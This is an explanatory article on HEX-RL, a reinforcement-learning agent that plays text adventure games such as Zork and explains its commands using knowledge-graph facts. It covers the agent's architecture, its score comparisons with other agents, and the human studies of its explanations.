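# HEX-RL: Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Text Games

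## Text games, knowledge graphs and what "inherently explainable" means

HEX-RL, short for Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning, is a program that learns to play text adventure games and gives reasons in English for the commands it types. It keeps what it has learned about the game world as a set of short, readable facts ("egg is in forest") and assembles its reasons from them. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) introduced it in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, a preprint of December 2021 that became a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. (The PDF in the conference proceedings prints the wrong co-authors; the preprint and the dblp bibliography agree on these three.)

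The program produces two sorts of explanation. An immediate explanation takes a sentence or two to name the facts that most influenced the program's choice of a single command. A temporally extended explanation covers a whole playthrough and keeps only the steps that seem necessary for reaching the goal. Peng and colleagues argue that careful design can make a game-playing program explainable without lowering its score, although researchers often assume that explainability lowers it.

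### What makes a text game hard

In a text game, also called interactive fiction, the player reads a description of a place and types a command such as "open window" or "go north", and the game replies with more text. The best-known example is *Zork*, which dates from 1977 at MIT. Infocom released it commercially in 1980 (*Playing With AI*, 2026). *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) released Jericho, software that connects learning programs to *Zork* and dozens of other games written by people for human players. HEX-RL uses Jericho to play its games.

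The player sees only the current room and has to remember the rest of the world. Points are rare. In *Zork*, the player earns 5 for taking a jewelled egg from a bird's nest, 10 for getting into the kitchen of a white house and 25 for going down to the cellar, with long stretches in between that earn nothing. Some of the most important moves earn no points either. The cellar is dark, and a monster called a grue eats anyone who lingers there without a light, so the player needs to have picked up and lit a lamp earlier, which earns no points. Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020), in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, call such places bottlenecks and report that most earlier programs failed to get through them consistently.

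The lamp example is also relevant to explanation, because a good account of why the player took the lamp has to mention a cellar the player had not yet seen.

### Learning from points

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (the program that acts) by trial and reward. In a text game, the agent issues a command, the game returns new text and sometimes points, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make commands that led to more points more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it has observed.

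HEX-RL trains by an actor-critic method. One part of its neural network, the actor, chooses commands. Another part, the critic, predicts how many points are still to come from the present situation. The version HEX-RL uses goes back to Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*. After each command the algorithm works out an "advantage":

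A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the critic's prediction for situation s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount on future reward, 0.9 in HEX-RL. Suppose the critic predicts 3 points, the agent takes the egg for 5, and the critic then predicts 2 more. Q is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 and the advantage is 3.8, so training makes "take egg" more likely in that situation and raises the critic's prediction for it. The lamp is difficult because, at a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward thirty commands away is reduced to about 4% of its original value.

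The number of possible commands is a separate obstacle. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. Hausknecht and colleagues reduce this number with templates, which are command patterns with up to two blanks, such as "put ___ in ___". A typical game has about 200 templates, which makes 200 × 700 × 700, or 98 million, possible commands. Perhaps a hundred of them would change anything at a given moment. Jericho can find these valid commands by trying candidates and checking whether the game world changes, and agents in HEX-RL's family use the result as an extra training signal, a considerable aid that human players don't have.

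### Turning descriptions into facts

HEX-RL's memory is a knowledge graph whose nodes are things and whose links are the relations between them. Each link is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (egg, is, interactable).

To fill the graph, HEX-RL asks a language model a fixed set of questions after every command: "Where am I located?", "What objects are around me?", "What am I carrying?" and "What attributes does each object have?" The model is ALBERT, a compact relative of Google's BERT. The method comes from Ammanabrolu and colleagues, who fine-tuned ALBERT on JerichoQA, a collection of about 221,000 training questions with answers drawn from the games' internal records. They excluded from the training set the games on which they later tested the agent. Simple rules then turn the answers into triples. If the answer to "What am I carrying?" is "egg", the graph gains (player,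 has, egg).

The result is readable but not always right. On the held-out games, Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that the model gave exactly the correct answer 40% of the time for *Zork I*, 64% for *pentari* and 8% for *deephome*. Even correct answers can be odd, because the attributes are flags that a game's programmer set for some internal purpose. In one JerichoQA example, a sheet of paper in a police chief's office is labelled "legible, animate".

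HEX-RL sorts the facts it extracts from the current situation into four sub-graphs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the *Zork* location Behind House, where the player carries the egg and stands next to a slightly open window, and a path leads east into the forest.

| Sub-graph | Facts at Behind House |
|---|---|
| Object attributes | (egg, is, treasure), (egg, is, openable) |
| Things carried | (player, has, egg) |
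| Things in the room | (window, in, behind house), (path, in, behind house) |
| Locations | (player, in, behind house), (forest, east, behind house), (north of house, north, behind house) |

HEX-RL keeps the full graph alongside the sub-graphs, and the full graph also includes everything from earlier rooms. Immediate explanations use only the sub-graphs, so they can include the window or the egg but not a lamp the player left three rooms back.

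### The agents that came before

HEX-RL is the latest of several agents that use a graph as memory, and it takes most of its parts from the earlier ones. *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2019) describes an agent that built a graph while exploring and used it to prune the list of commands it considered. It learned faster than agents without a graph. But it chose from a set of commands that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and they used the graph to speed up learning, not to explain particular choices.

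KG-A2C, the agent of Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, could compose commands from the full set of templates. It extracted triples with hand-written rules and a general-purpose tool for finding relations in text. It also introduced the graph mask, which fills the blanks in a template almost exclusively with things already in the graph. HEX-RL keeps this mask, so if ALBERT fails to extract the window, the agent is very unlikely to type "open window". But KG-A2C compressed the whole graph into one list of numbers before choosing a command, so a person could read the graph but not tell which facts had influenced the choice.

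Q*BERT, from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, replaced the extraction rules with the question-answering model, but its policy still received the graph as a single list of numbers. Peng and colleagues add that this policy doesn't use the relations between things. That seems to conflict with the description by Ammanabrolu and colleagues, whose graph encoder has separate weights for each type of relation. Either way, Q*BERT had no scores for ranking facts as reasons for an action.

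SHA-KG came closest. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*, used rules to split the graph into four sub-graphs, and the network learned attention weights that set how much each one contributes. In one example, the agent earned points by typing "lower implement", and the sub-graph of things in the room had the highest weight. This points a reader to the room's contents but not to a particular fact. Xu and colleagues also highlighted individual nodes, but with weights from a part of the network that mainly served another purpose. They tried several ways of adding up the attention and kept the one they thought interpreted the decisions best, which leaves some room for choosing the picture that makes most sense to the researcher. HEX-RL takes sub-graphs from SHA-KG and question-answering from Q*BERT, and extends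 the attention to single facts.

### What "inherently" covers

Peng and colleagues define "inherently explainable" narrowly. They mean that HEX-RL's belief state, its internal record of the world, "takes the form of a symbolic, human-interpretable knowledge graph". The usual alternative is to train an opaque agent, whose internal state is only numbers, and then use a second method to reconstruct plausible reasons for its actions from outside. Nobody has to reconstruct HEX-RL's beliefs, because the policy uses the same graph that a person can read.

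This claim covers what the agent works from but not how it decides. Neural networks still turn the graph into a command, and they contain no readable rules that a person could follow, as a short decision tree would. A separate encoder also feeds the room's raw text into the decision, so a word missing from the graph can still affect the choice.

The label "inherently explainable" fits the playthrough explanations less well because, as Peng and colleagues say, HEX-RL makes them after the fact. They run the trained agent 300 times, save the playthroughs and pass them through a series of filters. One filter is a separate language model that learned from human players and had no part in choosing HEX-RL's commands. Only the immediate explanations rest directly on the agent's readable state when it acts.

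### Whether explainability cost any points

Peng and colleagues tested HEX-RL on nine Jericho games, with five independent runs. They trained one version on the game's points alone and another with an added curiosity reward for finding facts that were new to its graph. With the curiosity reward, HEX-RL averaged 28.2% of the available points, compared with 30.8% for Q*BERT, 27.3% for KG-A2C and 27.2% for SHA-KG. Its best scores averaged 35.8%, compared with 34.9% for Q*BERT. They conclude that it performs comparably to the best agents of its kind. They report that HEX-RL did significantly better than Q*BERT on one game, worse on two and comparably on six, but they do not name the games.

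The scores match that count only loosely. The table below compares HEX-RL's averages with those Peng and colleagues report for Q*BERT, and with the averages in the two rival agents' own papers.

| Game (maximum score) | HEX-RL with curiosity | Q*BERT, per Peng and colleagues | Q*BERT, own paper | SHA-KG, own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zork1 (350) | 30.2 | 35 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| library (30) | 13.8 | 18 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
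| detective (360) | 276.9 | 274 | 246.1 | 308.0 |
| balances (51) | 10.0 | 10 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| pentari (70) | 44.7 | 50 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
| ztuu (100) | 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 25.2 |
| ludicorp (150) | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| deephome (300) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| temple (35) | 7.6 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

By Peng and colleagues' figures, HEX-RL trails Q*BERT by more than a tenth on three games, not two: *zork1*, *library* and *pentari*. HEX-RL's win is presumably *detective*, where the margin is about 1%. *Detective* also accounts for its entire lead over KG-A2C. On the other eight games, KG-A2C averages 23.5% and HEX-RL 22.1%.

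A more serious problem is that somebody most likely copied published scores for the rival agents into the wrong columns. The averages that Peng and colleagues list for SHA-KG match, on all nine games, the averages that Ammanabrolu and colleagues had published for Q*BERT. Their averages for Q*BERT match Q*BERT's published best scores on seven of the nine. Their best scores for SHA-KG are mostly the averages from Xu and colleagues, which would explain why SHA-KG's "maximum" on *temple* (6.9) is below its average (7.9). Peng and colleagues also state that all the agents trained for 100,000 steps, but the published figures come from runs of a million.

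Correcting for this helps HEX-RL in one comparison and hurts it in another. Q*BERT is the most useful rival for judging whether explainability lowers scores, since it is close to HEX-RL without the sub-graphs and the attention over them. Q*BERT had no curiosity reward, so the fair comparison is with the version of HEX-RL trained on points alone. That version averages 27.2%, and Q*BERT's own published averages work out to 26.6%, so the parts that make HEX-RL explainable do not seem to have lowered its score. On the eight games that Xu and colleagues report, however, SHA-KG averages 37.6% against 31.7% for HEX-RL with curiosity, and HEX-RL is behind on seven of them. Some of that gap may come from SHA-KG's longer training, but the abstract's claim of "matching state-of-the-art task performance" is hard to defend on these numbers.

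Peng and colleagues leave MC!Q*BERT out of their comparison. This stronger variant of Q*BERT returns to earlier points in a game to look for a way past bottlenecks, and its best scores average 35.7%, almost the same as HEX-RL's. Their appendix compares HEX-RL with DRRN, an older agent that picks from a ready-made list of valid commands. DRRN beats HEX-RL on *library* (17 to 13.8) and *ztuu* (21.6 to 5.1).

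All of these agents played poorly. HEX-RL's best score in *Zork I* was 40 out of 350, which is the total for the egg, the kitchen and the cellar. If its points came from those three, the agent may never have got past the dark room that requires the lamp.

The scores date from 2020 and 2021, and language models have since done much better. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through 25 Infocom games on average without hints, and 70% with the official hint booklets. Wizwand's *Text Adventure Game Playing on Jericho* lists APEX, an agent from May 2026, with 73 points on *zork1* and 103.4 on *deephome*, two of HEX-RL's test games. HEX-RL's best scores on them were 40 and 1.

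## How HEX-RL explains a single action and a whole playthrough

To produce an immediate explanation of a single action, HEX-RL takes the facts in the graph that its network weighted most heavily when choosing the command and turns them into English. It produces a temporally extended explanation, which covers a whole playthrough, by comparing hundreds of finished playthroughs.

### From text and graph to a command

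At each turn, the network receives four pieces of text: the room description, the game's reply to the last command, the inventory, and the last command. A recurrent encoder, which reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary, turns them into four vectors (lists of numbers), labeled o₁ to o₄.

A graph attention network does the same for the full knowledge graph. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, in which each node's vector incorporates information from the nodes linked to it, and the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The egg's vector, for example, incorporates information from "treasure", "openable" and the player who carries it. One more layer condenses the whole graph into a single vector, g.

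The network then combines the text with the graph. Without their constant terms, the first three equations that Peng and colleagues give are:

h = tanh(W₁o + W₂g)

α = softmax(W₃h)

q = g + α₁o₁ + α₂o₂ + α₃o₃ + α₄o₄

Each W is a table of learned numbers. The first line mixes every piece of text with the graph, and tanh squeezes the results to between −1 and 1. In the second line, softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The third line adds the weighted text to g, so the vector q combines the agent's information about the world with the parts of the current text that the network weights most heavily.

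The other three equations repeat the procedure with the four sub-graphs. Separate graph attention networks turn these into vectors s₁ to s₄, and q takes the place of g:

h′ = tanh(W₄s + W₅q)

β = softmax(W₆h′)

v = q + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + β₄s₄

The actor uses the final vector v, which represents the whole situation, to choose a command. One recurrent network picks a template such as "take ___" and another fills in the blank. Because q goes into v directly, the room's text and the older parts of the graph can affect the command regardless of the β weights.

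HEX-RL takes most of this from SHA-KG. Xu and colleagues explain that each weight in the short formulas is actually a list of weights, one for every position in the vector, so the network can rely on one sub-graph for some positions and on another for the rest.

The game's rewards train all of these weights, and no separate signal trains the network to produce good explanations. Peng and colleagues infer that a high β weight marks a part of the graph the agent needs to earn points. This inference assumes that attention weights can explain the agent's actions.

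### From weights to a sentence

To choose the facts for an explanation, HEX-RL ranks the nodes in each sub-graph by the sum of their attention weights. In an invented example, "egg" has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and "tree" has weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The totals are 1.2 and 0.4, so HEX-RL selects "egg" and the link that makes it part of a triple.

The equations produce weights for each sub-graph, but this step requires weights for each node, and Peng and colleagues don't explain how they derive the node weights. They also don't say how many facts HEX-RL selects, though their printed examples contain between one and three.

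A fixed template for each sub-graph then turns the triple into a sentence.

| Sub-graph | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | Object is attribute | "egg is interactable" |
| Things carried | I have object | "I have knife" |
| Things in the room | Object is in location | "trees are in forest" |
| Locations | Location 1 is in the direction of location 2 | "forest is in the north of house" |

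The printed explanations also include a pattern missing from this list, "I am in the Kitchen now", which presumably comes from triples such as (player, in, kitchen).

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the egg in *Zork*. At step 16 of a saved playthrough, the player is up a tree, beside the nest. The graph includes (tree, in, forest) and (egg, is, interactable). The agent types "take egg", which raises the score to 5. The egg has the highest weight, and the attribute template gives the explanation "egg is interactable".

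The sentence is true and names the right object, but it is a weak reason for the action. It would fit "open egg" or "throw egg" just as well, and it doesn't mention the points. The critic estimated the position's value at 5.7, but no template can express that estimate. The network also computes the weights before it chooses the command, so HEX-RL would have given the same explanation if the agent had typed "go down" instead.

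### When the explanation misses the reason

Immediate explanations work best when the command involves an object. In *Library*, a game about escaping from a library, the agent types "use key" and HEX-RL gives the explanation "I have key. key is interactable." The α weights can also highlight a phrase from the room's text, but for this command they highlight "The shelves are nearly bare", which is unrelated to the key.

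Movement is harder. Peng and colleagues list three failures, all of them movements:

- In the Rare Books Room of *Library*, the agent types "go west" and the explanation is "I am in the Rare Books now."
- In *Balances*, a game about collecting spells, the agent stands in grassland near a hut and types "go north". The explanation is "I am in the near Hut now", although the room's text mentions a faint path to the north.
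- On the forest path in *Zork*, the agent types "go up" and the explanation is "tree is interactable."

They trace such failures to two causes. Sometimes the graph can't represent the real reason for an action. It holds objects, attributes and places, but not reasons such as "I haven't looked there yet" or "there may be treasure up the tree". In other cases, the language model that fills the graph has made a mistake, and the explanation repeats it.

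The distinction between successful and failed explanations is not very clear. The paper's opening figure illustrates the method with nearly the same explanation for "go up" ("I am in the Forest Path now. trees are interactable"). One listed success seems to contain a false statement. HEX-RL explains "open bottle" in the kitchen with "I have bottle", but according to the room's text, the bottle is on the table. There may also have been no good reason for "go west" that HEX-RL could report, since the only exit mentioned in the Rare Books Room's description is to the north.

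### Why the lamp needs another method

In *Zork*, the player takes the lamp because the cellar, still many commands away, is dark. Attention couldn't explain this even with a perfect graph, because the β weights cover only the current situation. At most, it could produce "lamp is interactable".

HEX-RL saves 300 playthroughs, recording the text, graph, command, score, critic's value and immediate explanation for each step. It then uses three filters to search for later steps that could explain an earlier one. The result can be a line attached to a single command, such as "Agent needs this action to: take egg at Up a tree", or a shortened playthrough that leads to a stated goal.

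### Counting which steps occur together

The first filter, which Peng and colleagues call the Bayesian State Filter, works by counting. Let A be the step that needs an explanation and B a later step. The filter estimates the probability that a playthrough contains A, given that it contains B:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × C(A) / C(B)

C(A) and C(B) are the number of times steps A and B appear in the saved playthroughs. If each step appears at most once per playthrough, the formula gives the fraction of playthroughs with B that also include A. HEX-RL keeps B as a possible reason for A if the result is above 0.5. It repeats this process backwards from the goal to build a chain of steps.

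Peng and colleagues use "take egg" and "open egg" as their example, illustrated here with invented counts. If "open egg" occurs in 60 of the 300 playthroughs and "take egg" occurs in all of those 60, then P(take egg | open egg) is 60/60 = 1, and "open egg" becomes a reason for "take egg". If "take egg" occurs in 200 playthroughs altogether, P(open egg | take egg) is only 60/200 = 0.3. This difference suggests that opening the egg depends on taking it.

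The count works less well when several routes lead to the same place. Suppose 100 playthroughs include opening a window, and the agent reached it by four different routes, 25 times each. A step found on only one route scores 25/100 = 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the filter drops all four routes.

This matches a failure that Peng and colleagues report from *Zork*. The goal was to open the window behind the house, and the explanation kept only the last of the playthrough's eight commands, "open window". They say that the player has to get to North of House first and that too many paths lead there. Their transcript doesn't fully support this, because the player also reaches the window once from a clearing, without passing North of House. No single route was necessary, so there was some reason for the filter to reject each one. A useful explanation would have included the need to get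 behind the house by some route, but a filter that scores steps one at a time can't combine four routes into one requirement.

Habit causes the opposite error. If the trained agent opened the mailbox at the start of all 300 playthroughs and never used what was inside, "open mailbox" would still score 1 with every later step, as "take egg" does with "open egg". Similarly, if B happens in only one playthrough, everything the agent did before it scores 1. Peng and colleagues found in initial experiments that the filter became more accurate with more playthroughs, but adding playthroughs helps only with rare events, not with habits. Co-occurrence can't establish that a step was necessary. Replaying the game without the step would test this directly, by showing whether the agent can still reach the goal.

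### What a human player would do next

The second filter is CALM, a language model that suggests commands in text games, introduced by Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) in *Keep CALM and Explore*. They further trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 426 transcripts covering 590 games. The transcripts come from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play interactive fiction. The players are experienced but often don't know the game, and they make mistakes.

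CALM receives two consecutive observations and the command between them, and predicts the next command. When the player is in the living room in *Zork* holding a lantern, its suggestions include "turn on lantern", "open case" and "move rug". The last is the best move, since the rug hides a trap door.

HEX-RL uses CALM to check whether two steps belong together. It gives CALM the text and command of step A, followed by the text of step B, and collects 20 predicted commands. If the command the agent typed at B is among them, HEX-RL keeps B. For example, a person might well try "open egg" after "take egg".

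In CALM's training, the second observation always came directly after the first, but in HEX-RL, B may come many steps after A. The list of 20 is also so short that a necessary but unusual command can easily be missing. Yao and colleagues found that CALM's top 15 suggestions contained about 30% of the commands that would have had an effect at a given moment, and its top 30 contained about 40%. Peng and colleagues chose this filter hoping for more natural explanations. It does favour steps that people would expect, but that is not evidence of why the agent took them.

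### The semantic filter

A last filter keeps a later step B if at least one of four conditions holds:

- The two commands involve the same thing, as in "take egg" and "open egg".
- The graphs at the two steps share the same things, such as a lamp that appears at both.
- B happens in the place that A led to. If A takes the player into the kitchen, B happens in the kitchen.
- The step earned or lost points, or the critic gave it a high value, positive or negative.

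The filter is fairly permissive because meeting one condition is enough to pass it. The condition about shared things would exclude almost nothing if it applied to the full graph, which keeps facts from earlier rooms.

All three filters could in principle keep "take lamp". If only playthroughs with the lamp get beyond the cellar, "take lamp" scores 1 with any later step there. CALM may well predict "turn on lamp" in a dark room, and the lamp appears at both steps. But this requires saved playthroughs in which the agent got beyond the cellar, and there may have been none. The lamp is the paper's motivating example, but none of the four shortened playthroughs in the paper involves it.

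### What the shortened playthroughs keep

| Game and goal | Commands in the playthrough | Commands kept |
|---|---|---|
| *Zork*: take the egg | 5 | up, take egg |
| *Library*: take the book | 6 | undo door, south, take all |
| *Balances*: examine the pile | 11 | examine book, examine furniture, examine pile |
| *Zork*: open the window | 8 | open window |

Peng and colleagues count only the window example as a failure. The egg example is a clear success because the explanation leaves out the walk from the kitchen and keeps the climb and the egg.

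The explanation for *Library* is more doubtful. It rightly omits a detour into a computer lab, but it also omits "undo door with key", the command that unlocked the rare books room. It starts with the door already unlocked, so a reader who followed it from the beginning of the game would be stuck there. The agent may have unlocked the door with differently worded commands in different playthroughs, which would split the count just as the routes to the window do.

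*Balances* seems to show the problem with habits. The goal is to look at a pile of oats in a valley. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the player must first read a spell book or search broken furniture in a hut, but the shortened version keeps both actions and drops the walk north to the valley. Searching the furniture earned five points, so it meets the semantic filter's condition about points even if it had nothing to do with the oats.

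### From "causal" to "temporally extended"

Peng and colleagues called these shortened playthroughs "causal explanations" in the first version of the paper, from December 2021, and "temporally extended explanations" in the June 2022 revision. The second name fits the method better because the filters show only that steps tend to occur together, that people would expect one after the other, and that they share an object or a place. They don't show that one step caused or enabled another.

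However, the change is incomplete, because the later text still describes the method as learning "a graphical causal model", inspired by *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). Their model is causal in a stricter sense. For an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, they drew a graph by hand that shows which quantities influence which others, and through which actions. For example, building supply depots increases the number of depots, which eventually helps to destroy enemy units. While the agent trained, the system fitted equations to estimate the strength of each influence.

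Madumal and colleagues can use the equations to calculate what would happen in situations that never occurred. If someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the system works out when barracks would have been the better choice (in their example, with three supply depots) and compares that with the actual situation, which had one. It answers that the agent preferred to build a supply depot because it needed more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings. Madumal and colleagues also tested the equations by predicting the agent's next action with them. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot.

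Peng and colleagues say their method relates steps to one another "instead of generating counterfactuals". HEX-RL therefore can't show what would have happened if the player had left the lamp behind. The advantage is that nobody has to draw the causal graph in advance. Madumal and colleagues' approach does require this, which they call a weakness and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises. Their StarCraft II graph had nine variables and four actions. A graph for *Zork* would have to cover every room, object and puzzle, and whoever drew it would already need to know how to win the game.

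## What the human studies measured and found

Peng and colleagues tested HEX-RL's explanations in three studies, in which crowd workers read explanations and gave their opinions of them. One study compared immediate explanations with snippets of the game's own text, another compared immediate explanations with temporally extended ones, and the last compared temporally extended explanations made with more or fewer filters. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a study with users.

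### Graph facts against snippets of text

For the comparison with text snippets, Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people who were mostly unfamiliar with the games. Participants read a game description, answered questions about it and played a short demo. Each then judged 10 explanation pairs from a pool of 60 covering *Zork*, *Library* and *Balances*. This gave 400 comparisons, an average of six to seven per pair.

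The two explanations in each pair were for the same command. One was made up of graph facts turned into sentences, and the other was made up of the words in the game's text with the highest α weights. Peng and colleagues describe the text explanation as a baseline without a knowledge graph. But the formula for the α weights includes the graph, so the words seem to come from HEX-RL's own network. If so, the study compared two ways of explaining the same agent.

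A screenshot of the study shows one pair of explanations for an agent that types "examine furniture" in a ruined hut in *Balances*. The text version lists "furniture is matchwood", "silver coin" and "frotz spell". The graph version is "I am in the Ramshackle Hut now. I have furniture. furniture is interactable." The graph version is easier to read, but its second sentence is false, because the player is carrying a spell book, a coin and an engraving tool, and no furniture.

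Participants answered three questions about each pair:

- Which explanation makes you more confident that the agent made the right choice?
- Which one expresses more human-like thinking?
- Which one makes you understand why the agent made the choice?

Participants had to pick one of the two. They chose the graph version more often on all three questions, by a statistically significant margin. Peng and colleagues plot the share who chose each version in a bar chart but don't give percentages in the text.

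The participants often disagreed with each other. Peng and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4). If both options were equally popular, two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.2 would then mean they agreed 60% of the time, and 0.4 would mean 70%.

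Participants' comments help explain the preference. People who rejected the text snippets called them incoherent, which fits the list of fragments in the hut. The snippets did somewhat better on human-likeness than on the other two questions. People who preferred them on that question found them intuitive and the graph sentences robotic. One graph explanation from *Zork* was "Trees is north of north of house."

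### Whether three questions measured three things

The answers to the three questions were closely related. Peng and colleagues report these rank correlations, where 1 would mean that two sets of answers put everything in the same order:

| Pair of measures | Snippet study | Filter study |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and human-likeness | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Confidence and understandability | 0.70 | 0.86 |
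| Human-likeness and understandability | 0.89 | 0.90 |

"Human-like" and "understandable" are different ideas, so the correlation of 0.89 between their ratings suggests that most people answered both questions from one general impression, though good explanations may simply be good in several ways at once. Winning on all three measures is therefore weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

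The correlation also limits one of the paper's conclusions. Peng and colleagues write that the graph slightly reduces human-likeness but greatly increases understandability. That trade-off can appear only in answers where the two measures differ, and there can't have been many.

### Step-by-step explanations against shortened playthroughs

Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL's two kinds of explanation by asking people to rate five statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". At least five people rated each explanation. According to the first version of the paper, participants began by reading the goal and the full playthrough, with an immediate explanation at every step. They rated this, then read and rated the shortened playthrough.

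The shortened version scored significantly higher on goal context, the paper's term for whether readers who knew the goal could understand why the agent took those actions in that order. The scores for confidence, human-likeness, understandability and readability were similar. When asked for their reasons, most participants said the important steps alone made the agent's goals easier to understand than an explanation for every step.

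The order of reading could have produced the same result. Participants read the full playthrough before the shortened one, and rereading a story may make its purpose clearer, whatever steps the filters select. Peng and colleagues could have checked this by giving half of the participants the shortened version first. They could also have included a playthrough randomly cut to the same length, to test whether people valued the choice of steps or just the brevity.

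The order matters most where the shortened version has gaps. For example, the *Library* explanation in another screenshot omits the command that unlocked the door. Someone who had just read the full playthrough would, unlike a new reader, know about the key and might not notice the gap.

The confidence statement in the snippet study was about whether the agent had made the right choice. In this study, participants instead rated how confident they were that they could match the agent's score by following the explanation. No one then played the game to test this, and the shortened *Library* playthrough would have left a new player stuck at the locked door.

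### What each filter added

The last study tested the filters that shorten a playthrough. Peng and colleagues recruited 30 people to compare explanations made with the Bayesian State Filter alone with explanations that had also passed through CALM, the language model trained on human players' transcripts. They then used the same setup to compare explanations made with those two filters with explanations made with all three.

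| Filter added | Measures that improved significantly |
|---|---|
| CALM | Confidence, understandability |
| Semantic filter | Confidence, human-likeness, understandability |

Peng and colleagues had hoped CALM would make the explanations more natural, but human-likeness was the only measure it did not significantly improve.

The HEX-RL paper concludes that all three filters are necessary for coherent explanations. The study supports a narrower conclusion because it only added filters in a fixed order, so it never tested the semantic filter without CALM, or either of them without the Bayesian filter. Each filter removes steps, so adding one could only shorten an explanation or leave its length unchanged. Participants may have preferred the versions with more filters because they were shorter, and participants didn't have to check whether the remaining steps were enough to reach the goal.

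### Confidence in an agent that is often wrong

An explanation that makes people more confident in an agent's choice helps only if the choice is good. HEX-RL earns less than a third of the available points, and some of its commands look pointless. A useful explanation of one such command, "go west" in the Rare Books Room, would make the reader less confident in it.

In the snippet study, Peng and colleagues asked which explanation raised confidence more, but did not test whether explanations helped participants tell good commands from bad ones. They could have shown a mixture of both and counted how often participants told the two apart with each type of explanation. In *XRL-Bench*, a set of automated tests for explanation methods, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn more generally that relying too much on human evaluation may shift attention towards persuasiveness, because people tend to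 favour simple explanations.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose measuring what people can do with an explanation. They call this "actionability" and define it as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. They object that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it serves its intended purpose. Ratings can also depend heavily on who takes part and how the questions are worded.

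They focus on two purposes. One is debugging, where a developer wants to know what an agent is doing and why. A study can ask people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or work out what change in the situation would make it act differently. The other is teamwork between people and agents, where researchers can measure the team's score, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the task takes. (Gyevnar and Towers call these measures "objective" because they record behaviour. Xiong and colleagues reserve the word for measures that involve no people at all, so for them a prediction test is "subjective".)

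Text games suit this approach because they already record a score. One group could play *Library* with HEX-RL's shortened playthrough and another without it, and comparing their scores would directly test the statement about matching the agent's score. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a group without explanations in every study. The snippet study needed one too, because the room description for "take egg" already mentions a large egg covered in jewels, so a reader may understand the command without any explanation.

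### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers and colleagues put one of these proposals into practice in October 2025. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people moments from the games with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, for a total of 400 answers per method.

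| What the explanation consisted of | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

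People rated their understanding of the sentence about the next action almost as high as their understanding of the video, but their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. The forecast of rewards had the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy. Within each method, too, self-rated understanding did not track accuracy.

People's confidence in an answer indicated whether it was right with some methods but not others. With the video, people were right 31% of the time when unconfident and 60% when very confident. With the sentence, they were right 29% of the time when unconfident and 21% when very confident.

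The accuracy figures need careful interpretation. With the reward forecast, participants did well mainly on the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), because it was the only one with negative rewards and people could recognise it from the minus sign. The video showed the agent playing, so people may have recognised its goal as they would from watching any player. Towers developed both methods. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, that four questions per method is few, and that the survey had no attention checks.

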